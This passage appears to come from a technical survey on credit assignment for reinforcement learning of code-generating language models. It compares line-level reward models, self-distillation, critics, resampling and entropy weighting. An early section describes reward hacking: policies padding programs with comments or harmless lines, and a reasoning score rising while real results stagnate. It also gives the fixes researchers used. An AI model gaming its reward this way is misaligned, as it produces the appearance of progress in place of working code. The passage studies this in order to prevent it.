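More labels of the right kind also helped. Performance on LiveCodeBench rose as the researchers collected more programs for each problem, though this also took more resources.

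### Padding with extra lines and comments

During training, the policy learned to raise its line rewards without writing better code. If each line's score counts in full, a longer program earns more. The correct `best_window` would get 1 + 9 × 0.025 = 1.225. The silent version, with five positive lines and four negative ones, would get 0.25. Adding four harmless lines at the top would raise the faulty program's score to 1.25, which is higher than the correct program's.

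This is why the formula divides by the number of lines, which keeps the total within fixed limits. Padding can still raise the average score, though. Comments are the easiest padding because they are simpler to write than correct code and can't break anything. Adding nine comments at the top of the silent version, each scoring +1, would raise its reward from 0.028 to 0.139.

Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a neutral label of 0 when training the reward model. The nine comments would now lower the reward to 0.014. PRLCoder takes a simpler approach and tells the model in the prompt not to write comments.

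Some loopholes remain. A harmless statement such as `x = 0` is not a comment, so it can still score +1. If most lines of a program have negative scores, adding neutral comments reduces the penalty. A program that goes wrong on line 2 would score −0.194, and adding nine comments would halve that penalty. Both effects are small compared with the reward of 1 for passing, which is one advantage of keeping the weight low. The general theory of added rewards explains which kinds can be exploited this way.

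Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, had a similar problem with a model that scores the reasoning a policy writes before its code. When they added this score, from 0 to 1, to the test reward, the score climbed to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while results on LiveCodeBench stagnated. They then added the score only for programs that passed all tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.5% across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO without the reasoning score.

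This is the reverse of Dai and colleagues' weighting, which rewards lines mainly in failed programs. Fan and colleagues' score can separate programs in a group where all of them pass, but it adds nothing when all of them fail. Dai and colleagues' line rewards can still separate programs in that case. However, a misleading score does the most damage in failed programs, because no test result limits its effect. Masud and colleagues advise using process rewards only as a supplement and keeping them consistent with the final tests.

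### Larger steps and longer tasks

A line may be too small a unit to score. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to divide its program into functions and score the code after each one. Each label is the share of completions that pass, a noisy estimate, so they correct the labels during training. They train the reward model for one step on the current labels, check how well it predicts the test results of finished programs, and adjust the labels in the direction that would improve the prediction.

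They use the scores to pick the best of eight programs, not to train the policy. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.1% without selection. Selection raised this to 79.4% with a model that scores whole programs, 78.1% with one that scores each line, and 80.9% with their own model. The lead over whole-program scoring is only two problems, but they also report a lead with four other models. Line-by-line scoring beat whole-program scoring for the three weakest of the five models and did worse for the two strongest. Their method would give `best_window` just one score, since it is a single function.

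*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) questions whether code needs trained process reward models at all. It found that scores based on running the finished program were more useful than scores for single lines, which rate an incomplete solution. An existing language model given the test results also guided the search for a solution better than a specially trained reward model did.

Part of the difficulty is that models often misjudge individual steps. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) tested models on claims about a program's state partway through its execution. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 64.8% of the time and the older GPT-4o 72.6%, while running the code gives the answer without error. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a reward model trained for writing tests that expose bugs was right on 77.1% of steps that people had checked.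 Running code can replace a model's judgement about the value of a variable, but no single run can show whether an unfinished program can still be completed correctly.

*PRM-PBE* uses process rewards in reinforcement learning for programming by example, where a model has to work out a program from sample inputs and outputs. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains a reward model on 1,794 tasks based on real software issues and uses it to guide an agent without reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, such as reading a file or editing code, and takes the one with the highest score.

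Labelling by completion is a serious obstacle for such agents, because each completion may require many more edits and test runs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls it impractical for long tasks. It also found in experiments that models trained to score unfinished work can be sensitive to changes in the policy or in the software around it. This sensitivity is expected if the labels record what one policy could still repair. Dai and colleagues tried to allow for such changes by labelling programs from four stages of an earlier training run. But once the policy learns to write `range(last + 1)`, the first wrong line of the silent version moves from line 5 to line 6, and a reward model trained on the old labels will still mark line 5 as wrong.

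## Turning error messages into a signal for every token

A process reward model is separate from the policy, and its labels go out of date as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by having the current policy score its own programs after seeing the error message. *Distillation* usually means training a model to match the predictions of a stronger one. In the paper's method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains more text, including the error message.

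### Scoring the same program twice

SDPO has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of programs for a problem, and the training system runs the tests.
2. For each program, the system builds a new prompt from the problem, some feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly.
3. The model rereads its original program after this prompt and computes a new probability for each token. It writes nothing new.
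4. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.

Write $f$ for the feedback. For any token $v$ that could come at position $t$,

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable and negative if the feedback makes it less probable. The formula also covers tokens that the model could have written but didn't, so one failed program can show which alternatives to favour. In the coding experiments, the update uses the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Rereading takes little time, because a model can score all the tokens of a finished program in parallel but has to write them one after another.

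No reward appears in the formula, so the test results enter only as text. For a crash, the text gives the type of error, the line and the last input. For a wrong answer, it gives the input, the output and the expected output, so the silent version of `best_window` also produces a signal. If another program in the group passed, the prompt shows it as a correct solution and, according to the description of the prompt template, omits the error message.

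The prompt leaves out the failed program and attributes the feedback to an earlier attempt, so the model scores the old program as if it were a new answer to the longer prompt.

### Two tokens of the crashing version

Suppose every program in the group failed, and the feedback for the crashing version of `best_window` reports an `IndexError` on line 7. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

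| Token | Without the error | With the error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after `last = n` on line 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 |
| `k` in `nums[i + k]` on line 7 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The token on line 5 gets a penalty about 25 times as large as the one on line 7, although the error message refers to line 7. This could be because an index error in a sliding-window task suggests that the loop ran too far, which makes a smaller count more likely on line 5. On line 7, `nums[i + k]` is the natural expression with or without the error.

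The update also makes the minus sign that should have followed `last = n` more probable. If the error message raises the sign's probability from 0.55 to 0.88, its advantage is +0.47. RLTF's line penalty can only make tokens less probable.

But the model has to infer that, and it might instead assign more probability to the other repair, which puts `if i + k < n:` before line 7. If the error halved the probability of starting line 7 with `total`, from 0.90 to 0.45, that token would get a signal of −0.69, and a correct line would again receive part of the penalty.

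In a rollout that Hübotter and colleagues print in full, the program also crashes later than the mistake that caused it. It stops with a `TypeError` when it adds up a list, because it earlier filled the list with the characters 0 and 1 instead of numbers. Changing how the program fills the list or how it adds it up would fix the crash. In a simpler example, the program returns `range(1, n + 1)` and the feedback is "Don't include n". Most tokens have advantages near zero, and the update favours changing the end of the range.

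### The result on LiveCodeBench

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025. Averaged over three runs, SDPO raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a tuned version of GRPO, a difference of about ten problems. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many programs.

Two other algorithms that use whole-program rewards scored 40.1% and 41.2%. Restricting GRPO's update to the tokens the model was most uncertain about gave 37.8%, so updating fewer tokens did not help by itself.

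The final score comes from the same 131 problems the model trained on, and a random half of the scoring tests supplied the training feedback. The result therefore mainly measures progress on problems the model had practised.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) repeated the comparison with four seeds and separate training and test splits. After 80 steps, Qwen3-8B with SDPO scored 48.6% on the training problems but 30.1% on the test split. The splits may differ in difficulty, but the test score is close to the model's starting score of about 28% on the full set, so much of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

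The gain also depends on model size. Hübotter and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that SDPO clearly outperformed GRPO with the larger models but only slightly with the smaller ones. With an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A weak model may be unable to work out from an error message what it should have written.

Combining the two signals, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's advantage and 0.1 on SDPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly lowered the results for the larger ones.

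### More information or better placement?

SDPO could beat GRPO for two reasons. It uses more information, since an error message or a correct program contains more than a pass-or-fail result. It can also assign credit more precisely, by giving the tokens on line 5 a different advantage from those on line 7. Because SDPO differs from GRPO in both ways, comparing the two doesn't separate these effects.

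To separate them, Hübotter and colleagues kept the feedback the same and made the signal coarser in two stages:

- *Full distribution*: advantages for many possible tokens at each position.
- *Single token*: an advantage for only the most probable token at each position.
- *Whole program*: the average of the program's token advantages, applied to every token.

The whole-program version uses the error message but ignores the error's location. In the worked example, if the other 88 tokens had advantages of zero, it would give each of the 90 tokens an advantage of −1.44/90, or −0.016.

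The full distribution worked best, followed by the single token and then the whole program. Even the whole-program version clearly beat GRPO. Information and placement therefore both contribute. Moving from a single token to the full distribution helps in another way, by adding alternatives at the same position without making the location more precise.

Imitation is another way to use the same information. Training the model on correct programs that it wrote with feedback in its prompt gave 42.7%, only slightly more than GRPO. This training used twice as many generated programs for the same number of steps.

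A separate experiment varied the feedback. The first column of results shows how often the untrained model solved problems with that feedback in its prompt, and the second shows the student's accuracy after training for up to 60 steps:

| Feedback | Model with feedback, before training | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Test output only | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct program only | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
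| Both, plus the failed program | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages and failed tests alone gave 39.9%, no better than GRPO's 41.2% after 80 steps. The correct program, which the model had written itself, was more useful than this feedback, and combining the two worked best by a wide margin.

If the prompt shows the test output only when no program in the group passed, the extra 5.7 points come from groups in which every program failed. Part of SDPO's advantage would then be a remedy for sparse reward and not for poor credit assignment. (A correct program can also guide token credit when there is no error text at all.)

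Adding the failed program to the prompt made the model more likely to repeat it. The share of new attempts that produced the same test output as the original rose from 10% to 30%, and the trained student's predictions became less varied.

### Learning before the first success

Feedback should matter most when the model has never solved the problem. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time, with 16 programs per update. They chose nine problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving even once in 64 attempts.

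Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt.

The model could learn from feedback even when it could not yet solve the problem with that feedback. On 15 of the 19 problems in the wider hard set, the untrained model never succeeded with the feedback from one attempt in its prompt, but its token scores were still useful over many updates.

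SDPO needed fewer attempts on average than independent sampling on 11 of the 19 problems, but more on the other 8. The set contains only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

### When feedback did not help

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, found no benefit from feedback on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors. The model was GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters. Barnes first trained it on 80 other KernelBench tasks and then adapted it to five new ones. The score is the share of programs that are both correct and faster than a reference:

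| Self-distillation | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Without | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Feedback lowered the score with every seed. Barnes suggests that the feedback is redundant when a task has a continuous reward, such as the speed of the program. A model this large may also have learned enough about errors already.

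The first explanation doesn't fit the experiment well. In both versions, the self-distillation signal replaces the speed-based reward, so the feedback could not duplicate a reward in the same update. But the earlier training used that reward and may already have taught the model much of what the feedback could add.

The reason may be simpler. By the end of the earlier training, 98.4% of the model's programs were correct, so most feedback probably concerned speed rather than errors. A report that a program runs at 0.9 times the reference speed gives more information than a failed test, but it doesn't show which line is slow. The feedback prompt also included a correct program from the same batch, if there was one. If that program was slow, matching it could have pulled the model towards ordinary solutions.

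The experiment is also a weak test of self-distillation in general, because a few updates on five tasks are little evidence about a full training run. With seed 42, the model scored 37.5% before any adaptation, and neither version changed its score much. GRPO did no better, averaging 30.6% across three seeds at its best checkpoints.

### How well the gain reproduces

Several later papers that tried to improve SDPO also reran it on Qwen3-8B. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) trains the teacher as well as the student. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the token advantages with a method called CREDIT. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) introduces an alternative called DistIL.

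| Source | GRPO | SDPO | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | About 45% at step 120 | 48.1% | 49.8% |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* | 41.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* | 43.8% | 48.6% | – |

SDPO's score reproduces well, staying between 46.7% and 48.8%. Its lead over GRPO is much less stable, ranging from 1.7 to 7.6 points, mainly because the GRPO results differ. In Shen and colleagues' run, GRPO took about 120 steps to reach 45%, while SDPO took about 40. The original comparison reported results at step 80, when GRPO may still have been improving. The evidence that SDPO learns faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finishes with a much higher score.

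The DistIL figures also depend on the measure. SDPO leads GRPO by 5.6 points on "score", which the table uses, but by only 0.4 points on "accuracy". The gap can be wider with other models. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* found a lead of 13.2 points on the training problems for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 3.8 points for Qwen3-14B.

The modifications each add between 1.5 and 2.3 points to SDPO, or two to three problems out of 131.

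### Training the teacher

Li and colleagues argue that SDPO's teacher stops being useful as the student improves. In their runs, the gap between the teacher's scores for correct and incorrect programs shrank quickly.

*Variational policy distillation* therefore alternates between two kinds of update to the same parameters. Teacher updates train the model, with the feedback in its prompt, to make passing programs more probable and failing ones less probable. Student updates train it, without the feedback, to match the teacher's improved predictions. The best schedule had one teacher update for every five student updates. Training took 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

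Pass-or-fail results thus return to the training, but only through the teacher. Adding GRPO's signal directly to SDPO worked less well. Three methods of adding it scored between 44.9% and 47.5%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO alone.

When Li and colleagues started from a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, SDPO's performance fell to nearly zero. SDPO also collapsed in mathematics. Their own method delayed both failures, but GRPO ended up ahead each time.

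### Credit that isn't specific to the problem

Shen and colleagues found that SDPO can reward tokens that have little to do with the problem. In one solution to a problem about binary strings, the word `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

They explain this by adding up the advantages of all the tokens in a program $y$. If the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single probability distribution $P$, the sum is

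$$\sum_t A_t(y_t) = \log\frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)}.$$

The total therefore measures how much easier the program makes it to predict the feedback, not whether the program is correct. A crashing program makes its own error message easier to predict, so the formula, taken literally, could reward the crash. SDPO relies on the prompt, which asks for a correct solution, to make the error message penalise the crash instead.

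CREDIT checks whether a token would still be probable if the problem were different. It replaces the problem $x$ with another one, $x'$, from the same batch, but keeps the program and the feedback. The corrected advantage is

$$R_t(v) = A_t(v) - 0.1\,\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x', f, y_{<t}).$$

In an invented example, a generic token has a probability of 0.9 with the unrelated problem, and a problem-specific token has a probability of 0.05. The correction adds 0.01 to the first token's advantage and 0.30 to the second's, so the method shifts credit towards tokens that depend on the task. The method adds about 1% to the training time. Weights above 0.1 lowered the score.

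### Matching a better-informed teacher

Showing the teacher a correct solution can introduce a different kind of misplaced credit. If that solution calls the running sum `window`, the teacher may assign a lower probability to the name `total`, even though it is just as good and the student isn't shown the solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports related findings, including that teachers can favour the supplied solution and that some changes in probability carry no useful credit for individual tokens.

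These errors may not average out, unlike the noise from a whole-program reward. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that using SDPO's advantages to maximise the expected reward introduces bias, and compare them with a critic's predictions, which also introduce some bias but reduce noise. *Le Critique* (2026) likewise objects that matching the teacher changes which policy is optimal. It instead gives the extra information to a critic, which leaves the reward as the objective. But that critic cannot use feedback on the finished program, so it could not learn from the `IndexError`.

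*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) keeps the teacher but limits its role. The ordinary reward determines whether a token becomes more or less probable, and the difference between teacher and student sets only the size of the change. In a crashing program with a negative advantage, the line break on line 5 could get a larger penalty than neighbouring tokens, but a misleading teacher could not turn any penalty into a reward.

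*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) identifies the main failure of self-distillation as collapse, where the model gradually produces a narrower range of solutions. The review relates collapse to how the method weights tokens, what the teacher sees and how the teacher changes during training.

SDPO worked much better when the teacher changed more slowly than the student or not at all. When the teacher's parameters changed immediately with every student update, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Keeping the teacher fixed gave 48.8%, and two methods of updating it slowly gave 49.3% and 50.6%.

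The teacher's prompt can have a similarly large effect. Shen and colleagues also let the model reason before writing its program. When the teacher's prompt included only this reasoning, the student's accuracy peaked at 57.1% by step 35 and then fell to 26.7%. Including only the solution gave the best stable result.

### Linking a visible defect to a line of code

In SDPO, the model has to infer which tokens caused a failure. With charts, web pages and slides, software can sometimes identify where the fault is. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) gives the teacher an image of the result and records which code statement drew each part. If a legend covers data in a chart, the method can trace the overlap to the statement that placed the legend.

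Each statement gets a responsibility score $r_s$ between 0 and 1, based on how closely the region it drew matches the region of a defect. Its tokens then have a weight of

$$w_s = 1 + (\alpha - 1)\,r_s,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest possible weight. With $\alpha = 3$, a score of 0.5 doubles a statement's weight relative to code with no visible defect. The method divides by the sum of the weights, so a page with many defects does not automatically get a larger update. If the code crashes before drawing anything, the teacher sees the error message instead.

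Dong trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can read images, and combined the weighted signal with a GRPO reward for the whole result:

| Task | GRPO alone | Visual self-distillation and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Web pages | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| Slides | 58.2 | 60.7 |

The gains are consistent, and the combined method matched GRPO's final results with about 29% as many generated programs. But this method adds the image, the token-by-token signal and the weights all at once. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would keep the first two and weight every statement equally. Dong reports no such run, so the gains could come entirely from the extra information in the image.

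## Estimating each token's contribution from test results alone

Passes and failures can locate a mistake even without error messages, traces or screenshots, if the training system can estimate how likely the policy was to go on to pass the tests from each point in the program. That probability is the *value* of the code written so far. If a line lowers the value, the size of the drop measures how much harm the line did.

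### Predicting success with a critic

PPO trains its critic to predict the value. Write $V_t$ for the prediction just before token $t$, and let the actual reward take the place of the prediction after the last token. The change in the prediction at token $t$ is $\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$, and the token's advantage is

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count. In the earlier example, the critic's prediction for the crashing version of `best_window` drops from 0.7 to 0.1 on line 5. If the drop comes at the line break after `last = n` and the final reward is 0, the advantages are:

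| Tokens | Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to `last = n` | 0 | −0.7 |
| The line break that ends line 5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Lines 6 to 9 | 0, except −0.1 on the last token | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the mistake receives nearly all the penalty, but a wrong prediction would shift the penalty to other tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, so a wrong prediction only adds noise. However, the correct tokens before the mistake are penalised along with it, and only the tokens after it avoid most of the penalty.

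Shojaee and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to code in PPOCoder, but training an accurate critic has proved difficult. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to $\lambda$. At the common setting of 0.95, the final reward's contribution to the critic's training targets shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so only about 1% of it reaches the start of a 90-token program. Training the critic in advance and using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets raised PPO's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

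A larger critic may not help. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed policy's success in mathematics. Critics of all sizes made similar errors, and the results varied sharply between random seeds. The paper argues that a single pass through the network allows too little computation, and it reports better predictions from a critic that reasons in words first. The argument should apply at least as strongly to code, where predicting success can require working out what the program will do when it runs.

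Critics can also react late. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic's predictions for mathematics fell only after the error, when a contradiction appeared. On the crashing version, a critic that behaved this way might place the blame on line 7, the same line identified in the traceback. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a worse failure called *value collapse*, in which the critic predicts nearly the same number everywhere. With $\lambda = 0$, the program's last token would then receive almost the entire result.

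Results with learned critics on code are mixed. *TPPO* (2026) reports that ordinary PPO lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on LiveCodeBench from 61.9% to 57.6%, while a version whose critic tracks changes in value more closely raised it to 73.1%. Averaged across the paper's coding tests, that version's lead over PPO was smaller, at 7 points. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO was unstable when training a model to criticise code, and used GRPO instead. Ordinary PPO was competitive in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which compares it with a method that predicts the reward from the policy's own internal states. On code, PPO scored 73.1% against 71.8% with one model, and 62.5% against 64.0% with another.

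### Resampling from the middle of a program

A language model can resume writing from any point in a text, so a training system can measure the value instead of predicting it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this at each step of a solution. The current policy writes several continuations, and the share that succeed is the estimated value. The change in value across a step becomes the advantage of every token in it. The policy is not trained on the continuations themselves. Dai and colleagues use similar completions to label data for a reward model, but VinePPO's estimates stay up to date because they always come from the current policy.

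Suppose that, for the silent version of `best_window`, 6 of 8 continuations pass after line 4 but only 1 of 8 after line 6. (All the pass counts in this example are invented.) Lines 5 and 6 together lower the pass rate by 5/8, so each of their tokens gets −0.625. This takes 16 extra programs. Measuring after every line separates the two:

| Point in the program | Continuations that pass | Advantage of the preceding lines |
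|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | 6 of 8 | – |
| After each of lines 1 to 4 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| After line 5, `last = n - k - 1` | 3 of 8 | −0.375 |
| After line 6, `for i in range(last):` | 1 of 8 | −0.25 |
| After lines 7 and 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| After line 9 | The program fails | −0.125 |

Line 5 gets the largest penalty. Lines 6 and 9 get smaller ones because each was a chance to make up for the mistake.

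The full table needs eight continuations from each of nine points, or 72 extra programs for one rollout. Later continuations are shorter, so the policy writes only about as many tokens as 40 complete programs contain, but the tests still have to run 72 times. Sixteen rollouts need 1,032 extra programs, even if they share the estimate before line 1.

Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If the true pass rates before and after line 5 were 75% and 37.5%, the measured drop would have a standard error of about 23 percentage points, more than half the true drop. Correct lines would also receive small random rewards and penalties. But these errors average out over many programs, because the estimate is right on average with any number of continuations.

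Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO only on mathematics, usually with nine continuations per reasoning step. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer training steps, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. Increasing the number of continuations from one to three and then nine improved accuracy and shortened training overall. The time saving could be smaller for code, because running a set of tests usually takes longer than checking a mathematical answer.

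Resampling also provides a way to check a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated true values from 256 continuations per step and asked which of five possible next steps was best. For most of training, PPO's critic did little better than chance. Yet the same critics scored well on *explained variance*, a standard measure of their quality:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)},$$

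where $R$ is the final reward and $V$ the prediction. The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards. One possible reason is that a critic can score well across many problems by recognising which ones are easy, without being able to tell a good next line from a bad one.

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the critic's explained variance among rollouts for the same problem. When it is zero or negative, the critic adds more noise than it removes, so the method uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. On mathematics tasks, it scored 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. The researchers did not test it on code.

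### Comparing rollouts that share a beginning

Rollouts for the same problem often begin with the same text, so a group already contains some alternative continuations. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use these in a method called TEMPO, which writes no extra programs. TEMPO arranges the group as a tree that branches wherever two texts part. The value of a prefix is the average reward of all the rollouts that begin with it, and the advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

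$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r) + V_{t+1} - V_t}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Without the two values, this is GRPO. The value changes only where the texts part, so all other tokens keep their GRPO advantage.

Take the group with one correct program, one that crashes and two with the silent bug, which differ only on line 5. Through `last = n`, all four share a value of 0.25. The three that continue with a minus sign share a value of 1/3. These are the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation:

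| Token on line 5 | Program | GRPO part | Change in value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after `last = n` | Crashing | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Minus sign after `last = n` | Correct | +0.75 | +0.08 | +0.83 |
| Minus sign after `last = n` | Each silent one | −0.25 | +0.08 | −0.17 |
| Line break after `last = n - k` | Correct | +0.75 | +0.67 | +1.42 |
| Second minus sign | Each silent one | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

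The two tokens that make a program wrong get at least twice the penalty of the tokens around them.

This works because the programs are identical until the bug. Suppose instead that a correct program names the running sum `total` and a silent one names it `window`, so that they first differ on line 3. If the group contains only these two programs, the value rises from 0.5 to 1 at `total` and falls to 0 at `window`, so `window` gets twice the penalty of any other token. Line 5 gets no extra penalty because the programs stopped sharing a prefix on line 3. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* makes the same objection, that programs may first differ somewhere other than the place that causes the failure.

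This blame averages out over many groups, but it adds noise to the earliest arbitrary choice and doesn't help locate the mistake. When a model reasons in words before writing code, its attempts usually diverge even earlier, within the reasoning.

Tran and colleagues found that models learned faster on problems whose rollouts branched more often. When rollouts shared hardly any text, TEMPO behaved like GRPO. Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems when trained with TEMPO, compared with 87.6% with GRPO. They tested TEMPO on mathematics and medicine, and report no results on code.

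### Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty

*Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is low where one token is almost certain and high where several are plausible. The policy already computes these probabilities, so weighting tokens by entropy takes almost no extra computation. A common approach concentrates the update on high-entropy tokens, since those are the points where the policy could plausibly have produced something else.

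Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, argue against penalising uncertain tokens heavily when an attempt fails. They took correct and incorrect mathematics solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base and sampled 64 new continuations from confident and uncertain passages. Incorrect solutions recovered 16.3% of the time from uncertain passages and 7.0% from confident ones. A heavy penalty can therefore fall on points from which the policy might still have recovered.

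EAPO gives more weight to uncertain tokens in successful attempts and to confident tokens in failed ones. The weight is proportional to $e^{\kappa h}$ after a success and $e^{-\kappa h}$ after a failure, where $h$ is the token's entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ sets how strongly entropy affects the weight. With $\kappa = 1$, the most confident tokens in a failed program get 2.7 times the penalty of the most uncertain ones.

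For the silent version, EAPO could penalise the wrong line more heavily. If the policy's entropy is high at the second minus sign on line 5 but low throughout line 7, the correct line 7 gets the larger penalty. EAPO is more useful when the policy writes `last = n - k - 1` with low entropy every time. Entropy measures how strongly the policy prefers a token, which is weak evidence of whether the token is right.

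EAPO improved results in mathematics, for example raising Qwen3-4B-Base's score on one competition from 12.5% to 20.2%. The evidence on code comes from other entropy methods and is unfavourable. Hübotter and colleagues found that updating only the most uncertain tokens did worse on LiveCodeBench than ordinary GRPO. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an entropy method called GTPO on three models, and its average code score was roughly half of GRPO's on each. GTPO also did badly in their mathematics tests, so the settings may not have suited it.

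### Rescoring a program in hindsight

In October 2026, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, proposed a method called HP-RLVR that needs only one rollout per problem. Like SDPO, it has the policy score a finished program twice. For the second scoring, the prompt also contains the rest of the program and a short report such as "the solution passed 7 of 10 tests". The advantage of token $t$ is

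$$A_t = (R - b)\,w_t,$$

where $b$ is the average reward of all earlier rollouts. The weight $w_t$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The reward sets the direction of the update, and hindsight sets only its size.

A token can get a large weight without being a mistake. In an invented example, the policy was equally likely to call the running sum `total` or `window`. The rest of the program uses `total`, so in hindsight that name is almost certain, and the formula gives it a weight of about 0.31. If the test report lowers the probability of the buggy second minus sign on line 5 from 0.40 to 0.10, and the alternative is a line break, the minus sign gets a weight of only 0.09, less than a third of the weight on the arbitrary name.

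With Qwen3 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, the code results were:

| Model size | GRPO, pass@1 | HP-RLVR, pass@1 | GRPO training time ÷ HP-RLVR training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.78% | 25.11% | 1.48 |
| 4 billion | 37.29% | 37.24% | 1.45 |
| 8 billion | 40.65% | 38.87% | 1.46 |

GRPO used eight programs for each problem, while HP-RLVR used one. On coding problems, HP-RLVR was faster at every model size but never more accurate, and at 8 billion parameters it solved about 19 fewer problems. In mathematics, HP-RLVR scored higher than GRPO at all three sizes, with 65.73% against 63.07% for the largest model.

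Both methods trained for 100 steps, so the comparison doesn't show which is better given the same computing time. Each result comes from a single training run and is the best of four checkpoints. Chen and colleagues did not test a version that weights all tokens equally, which would have shown whether the hindsight scores helped or whether one rollout and a running average were enough.

### Comparing the model's internal features

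TEMPO can compare two programs only while their text is identical. SAEPO, published in November 2026, compares the policy's internal states instead, so similar tokens can match even in programs with different names and layouts. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts an internal state into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

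SAEPO scores each token by how closely its features match those in the correct rollouts for the same problem, minus how closely they match those in the incorrect ones. It then rescales this score and adds it to the GRPO advantage. If the second minus sign on line 5 resembles tokens in other silent programs more than any in the correct ones, it gets an extra penalty. Tokens get no score when every program in the group passes or every program fails, because the score requires both correct and incorrect rollouts.

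The pass rates on code, in per cent, changed as follows when Zhao and colleagues added SAEPO to GRPO:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | LeetCode problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4.66 → 6.81 | 12.28 → 11.40 | 8.47 → 9.11 |
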